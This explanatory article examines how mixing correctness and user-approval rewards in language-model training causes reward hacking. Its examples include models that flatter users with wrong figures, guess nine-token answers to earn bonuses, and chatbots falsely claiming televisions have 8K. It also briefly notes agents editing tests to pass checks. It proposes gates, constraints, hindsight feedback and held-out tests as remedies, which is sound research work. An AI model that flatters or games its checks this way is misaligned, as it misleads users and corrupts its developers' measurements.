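C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, P runs from 0 to 1, and λ sets the size of the approval bonus. The table scores three replies to the shop owner, with w = 0.4 and λ = 1.

| Reply | C | P | Weighted sum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluntly corrects the figure to 25% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Warmly confirms 20% | 0 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Kindly corrects the figure to 25% | 1 | 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

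The weighted sum gives the flattering wrong answer a higher reward than the blunt correction. The gate gives the wrong answer no reward and still rewards the kind correction more than the blunt one.

Giving correctness more weight would fix this example, but it isn't reliable. Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.9 and approval 0.1, and a problem is so hard that all sixteen of the model's attempts are wrong. Eight of them flatter the user and score 0.1, and the other eight score 0. The usual group comparison divides by the spread of the rewards, so the flattering answers get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. Correct answers would get the same +1 if half the group were right, so the small weight on approval makes no difference here. With a gate, all sixteen answers score 0, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

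The gate formula comes from *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026). The paper also proves, for a simplified case with two yes-or-no rewards, that any rule treating both rewards equally drives training towards whichever is easier to earn, even if the model starts out favoring the other.

They tested this on mathematics problems with two artificial bonuses, one for answers shorter than 200 tokens and one for negative final answers, although only about 5% of the problems had a negative answer. The table shows how often a four-billion-parameter Qwen model solved a problem at least once in four attempts.

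| Reward | Solved, with brevity bonus | Average length | Solved, with negative-answer bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only (no bonus) | 63.4% | 310 tokens | 63.4% |
| Equal weights | 22.0% | 9 tokens | 4.1% |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 21.3% | 9 tokens | 61.6% |
| Reward only if both conditions hold | 21.9% | 9 tokens | 5.1% |
| Gate | 58.1% | 175 tokens | 63.2% |

With equal weights, the model stopped reasoning and guessed. A smaller model, asked for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21, answered only "1". When trained with the gate, it worked out the correct answer, 4, in a few lines.

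The 0.9 and 0.1 weights avoided the negative-answer trick in this model, but they failed in the smaller one, which solved only 4.0% of the problems. Developers therefore can't assume that weights safe for one model will be safe for another.

The fourth row shows that a gate can also be too strict. When the reward required an answer to be both correct and short, a correct but long solution earned nothing, and the model again ended up guessing. In the shop owner's case, a blunt correction should therefore earn some reward even if nobody likes it.

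The evidence doesn't yet cover the conflict between correctness and user approval, because Li and colleagues tested rewards for brevity, speed and the sign of an answer, but not for user approval. Their gate also needs one reward that clearly should take priority. They suggest finding it by training briefly on each reward alone and choosing the one that changes the model least, since easy tricks tend to cause large changes. This method identified correctness as the priority in every test, but they acknowledge that a small change doesn't guarantee a trustworthy reward.

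A gate is also only as reliable as its check. An agent can pass by editing the test, and a correct answer gets no reward if the test wrongly rejects it. A correctness gate doesn't prevent flattery about things it doesn't check. A reply could correct the growth figure to 25%, call a reckless expansion plan brilliant and still receive the full bonus.

### Constraints and adaptive weights

Another approach is to set a target for each reward. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, call the score at which more reward starts to reduce real quality the "proxy point", and train the model to

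stay as close as possible to the starting model, subject to average reward i ≥ θᵢ for every reward model i

where θᵢ is that reward model's proxy point. To solve this, the training maximizes

closeness to the starting model + Σ μᵢ × (average reward i − θᵢ)

and adjusts the weights μ as it goes. If a reward is below its target, its weight rises, and if it is above, its weight falls. In the version that worked best, the average reward had to match the target, and the weight could become negative to push an excessive score back down.

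The two best constrained methods beat ordinary training, and setting the targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results. But the experiment used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations, and it used other automatic measures of text quality instead of human judgment. The method also needs some access to the true objective to find the proxy points, and a developer who could easily measure real quality would have less need for a proxy.

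A constraint on an average also protects users less than a gate on each answer. Suppose a company requires 95% of answers to be correct. The model can give 50 wrong answers in every thousand and still meet the target. If 50 of those thousand users badly want to hear that their wrong figure is right, the model earns the most reward by agreeing with them. When Li and colleagues adapted constrained training to their brevity test, the model again collapsed to nine-token answers and solved 22.2% of the problems. Their setup differed from the original, so this doesn't refute the earlier result, but it shows that constraints alone don't prevent the problem.

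Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, change the weights without setting targets. Their method gives more weight to rewards that are lagging, unstable or no longer improving, and less to those that are already high. They also show how an ordinary sum failed. With equal weights for accuracy, format and length, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 in five training steps while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090.

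On three mathematics tests, a Qwen model trained with fixed weights averaged 37.5% accuracy, down from 55.9% before training. With adaptive weights, it reached 60.7%. The adaptive version scored about 25 points lower on format and length, so averaging all three measures would have ranked the less accurate model higher (75.4 against 66.8). Developers therefore need to compare mixes on each measure separately.

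Adaptive weights could backfire when one of the rewards is user approval. If the model corrects users and their ratings lag, the method will put more weight on ratings, which could teach the model to stop correcting users. Yuan and colleagues let developers set a standing preference for some rewards, but developers then have to choose weights again.

### Limiting how much preference training the model gets

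DeepSeek limited its use of preference rewards and kept them separate from rule-based rewards. R1's last round of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps and used preference rewards only in the final 400. The developers had found that longer training on these rewards "may lead to reward hacking". For tasks such as writing, where they had no reliable reward, they used human-annotated examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

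In 2026, the Amazon team that post-trained an open model made RLHF the last stage for a similar reason, while V4 dropped the mixed stage. These are only two recipes, and other companies may use quite different ones.

The number of steps is only a rough measure of the dose, because a few large updates can change a model more than many small ones. A larger β, the penalty for moving away from the starting model, also limits the dose. In the earlier example, agreement rose from 20% to 90% with a β of 0.1. With a β of 0.5, it would have risen only to about 34%.

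However, a larger β weakens everything the model learns from the votes, including any preference for clear explanations as well as the harmful effects. Limiting this learning works best if the useful effects come before the harmful ones, as they did in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, where quality rose before it fell.

Developers can track both signals during training and look for the point where task performance starts to fall while the preference reward keeps rising. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes indicators for deciding when to stop. Suppose a company checks its model every 100 steps. Over four checkpoints, the preference reward rises from 0.60 to 0.66, 0.70 and 0.72, while the share of false claims that the model corrects goes from 88% to 89%, 84% and 75%. The company should keep the second checkpoint, which corrects the most false claims,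 even though the later ones have higher rewards.

### Repairing the preference data

If the preference data reward flattery, developers can try to correct the data before training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking whether the user's claim in each conversation is valid, then reweighting the data so that pressure to agree is not concentrated in conversations where the user is wrong. This method is still untested.

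Reweighting preference data can reduce a reward model's learned preference for agreement without removing it. For example, suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs in which one answer is more agreeable than the other. In 8,000 of them the user's claim is valid, and the more agreeable answer wins 65% of the time. In the other 2,000 the claim is false, and the more agreeable answer wins 55% of the time. A reward model that can't tell the two kinds apart will learn that agreement wins 63% of the time. Giving both kinds equal weight lowers that figure only to 60%, because voters preferred agreement even when the claim was false.

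The developer could ask experts to relabel the false claims. If the agreeable answer then wins only 10% of those pairs, it wins 37.5% overall under equal weighting. The same reward model would then learn to penalize agreement in general, and might score a reply lower for confirming a correct 25%. The counterfactual training of Bharadwaj and colleagues overcorrected in a similar way for lists and sycophancy. To avoid this, the reward model needs information that helps it distinguish false claims from true ones, such as the correct figure or the result of a calculation.

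Developers can also change how they collect preferences. A company could ask the shop owner separately which reply is clearer and which figure is right, then use only the answer about clarity as a preference signal. It could also show the owner the calculation before the vote, or ask someone with no stake in the shop to judge the replies instead. But an owner who has just seen the calculation is no longer judging replies under ordinary conditions, and an outsider, though perhaps less swayed by flattery, knows less about the business.

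DeepSeek took some less demanding precautions with its preference data for R1. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order. The developers kept only pairs with a clear difference in score, and kept the chosen and rejected answers similar in length across the dataset. This left 66,000 pairs. These steps reduce the effects of chance, position and length, but not the bias toward flattery that Bharadwaj and colleagues found in language-model judges.

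### Asking for feedback after the outcome

The shop owner may like the agreeable reply today and regret it when the bank rejects the letter. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, is designed to capture the later judgment. After the conversation, the user makes a decision and a language model simulates the outcome. Someone rates the chatbot only after that simulation.

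In the main example, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot has information about the features of three televisions. In the experiments, a large Llama model played the customer and judged the conversations. A chatbot trained on the simulated customer's immediate feedback falsely claimed that two of the televisions had 8K. When the simulated customer gave feedback only after learning what it had bought, the trained chatbot correctly said that none of them did.

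The method depends on keeping the simulated outcome independent of what the chatbot said. If the customer buys a television without 8K, the simulation shows that it lacks 8K, whatever the chatbot claimed. A false promise therefore can't improve the outcome the customer sees. Liang and colleagues argue that this works even if the simulator makes some mistakes, as long as the chatbot can't influence those mistakes.

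Two hundred people then tested the trained chatbots. Each participant had to find a product that met a given requirement, asked a chatbot about it, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot's service. Buyers then learned whether the product was suitable, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
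| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit to the user | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The benefit is −1 for buying an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so someone who pays $1,000 when an $800 option would have been enough scores 0.8.

The first ratings were practically the same, so an A/B test that collected ratings right after the conversation would probably have found no difference between a chatbot that helped people and one that misled them.

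These outcomes were easy to simulate because a television either has 8K or it doesn't. Whether the shop owner should borrow money to expand is harder to simulate because it depends on future sales, competitors and luck. Good advice can also turn out badly, so a rating based on a single outcome may penalize a sensible reply. The improvement carried over only partly to other tests. After training on shopping alone, the average score on a set of hallucination tests rose from 0.44 to 0.50, but a measure of sycophancy fell only from 0.685 to 0.667.

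A company could instead ask real users again a month later. This avoids the simulator, but many users won't answer, and those who stopped using the product because of bad advice may be the hardest to reach. The company may also have replaced the model by then. Some users never discover a mistake, so the company would still need to check the facts in some way.

### Rubrics from experts or principles

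For tasks without a single right answer, developers can have experts write a rubric, or derive one from a document such as OpenAI's Model Spec. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, a language model gives each criterion a score from 0 to 4, which the developers convert to a scale from 0 to 1. The total is

rubric reward = Σ (importance × score) / Σ importance

This makes the standard explicit, so people can inspect and revise it. It also lets a developer reward judgment that no simple test can measure, such as mentioning the main risk of a loan. But *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* points out that the method depends heavily on the quality of the scoring model.

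A weighted average can also let several minor virtues outweigh a serious mistake. Suppose a rubric for replies to the shop owner gives a weight of 3 to stating the correct growth rate, and 1 each to warmth, an offer of help and clear writing. The blunt correction is clear but not warm and offers no help, so it scores 4/6, or 0.67. The agreeable wrong reply meets every criterion except correctness, so it scores 3/6, or 0.50. If someone adds two reasonable-sounding criteria with a weight of 1 each, acknowledging the owner's work and encouraging them, the blunt correction falls to 4/8, or 0.50, and the wrong reply rises to 5/8, or 0.63.

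The remedy is to require the correct figure first and apply the other criteria only to replies that have it. FrontierCode's "blockers" work this way for code. Experts can mark which mistakes in a field are serious enough to rule out a reply.

Developers also need to word rubrics carefully, because a rubric for supportiveness can end up rewarding agreement, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues found. A safer criterion would be "acknowledges the user's feelings without endorsing a false claim". Before training, developers can test a rubric on a few hundred pairs in which one reply is kind and correct and the other is flattering and wrong. If the flattering reply scores higher in many pairs, training on the rubric is likely to make the model more sycophantic.

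Varying the criteria during training may not be enough to prevent this. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out some rubric items at random to make the reward harder to exploit. When Li and colleagues tried the method with separate rewards for correctness, brevity and negative answers, the model still exploited the last two, which were easy to earn, and its accuracy fell sharply. Because the method leaves out items regardless of their importance, it sometimes removes the reward for correctness.

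### Tests that stay out of training

All these methods can fail in ways that their own rewards don't show. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends evaluating the finished system with new human judgments, adversarial prompts, safety tests and checks on whether its confidence matches its accuracy. Developers who mix preference and task rewards also need tests of sycophancy and honesty that weren't used in training.

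A good test of sycophancy pairs false claims with true ones. In one version of the shop owner's question, the owner claims 20% growth and the model should correct it. In the other, the owner claims 25% and the model should confirm it. Without the second version, a model that contradicts everyone would get full marks. The test should also include questions about the user's own conduct, where models seem most likely to flatter, and tasks that the model can't complete, to check whether it reports that it can't.

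SycoDrift, the set of 3,298 messages from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, could provide some of these questions, since each message is labeled for whether the user's claim is valid. None of the claims are valid, however, so a developer would have to add some that are. Because user profiles can increase inappropriate agreement, it makes sense to run the test with and without one. The researchers suggest that an assistant may need to leave the profile out when a task calls for factual correction.

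The test has to be large enough to detect a small change. If inappropriate agreement rises from 5% to 7%, a 3,298-question test can detect the increase, because the margin of error on the difference is about ±1.1 points. With 300 questions, the margin would be ±3.8 points and the developer would probably miss the increase.

To find out whether a mix works, the developer can train three versions from the same checkpoint for the same number of steps and compare them. The invented results below show what success might look like.

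| Measure | Task rewards only | Preference rewards only | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes won against the starting model | 50% | 58% | 55% |
| Benchmark accuracy | 82% | 78% | 82% |
| False claims corrected | 85% | 65% | 86% |
| True claims confirmed | 93% | 97% | 95% |

The mix wins fewer votes than preference training alone, but it keeps the accuracy and honesty of the version trained only on task rewards. If it had won 58% of the votes while correcting only 75% of false claims, some of the extra approval would probably have come from flattery. Developers can also check by collecting ratings again after the outcome is known. These should be about as high as the first ratings, as they were for the chatbot trained on hindsight.

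Prepared tests will still miss problems that nobody anticipated. After withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it planned to add an opt-in "alpha" phase for some launches, in which users would try a model early and give feedback. However, these volunteers aren't typical users.

Developers who use a test to choose between mixes or decide when to stop training need a second test, with different questions, that nobody looks at until the release decision. They also need to be prepared to stop the launch if the model does poorly on the second test.
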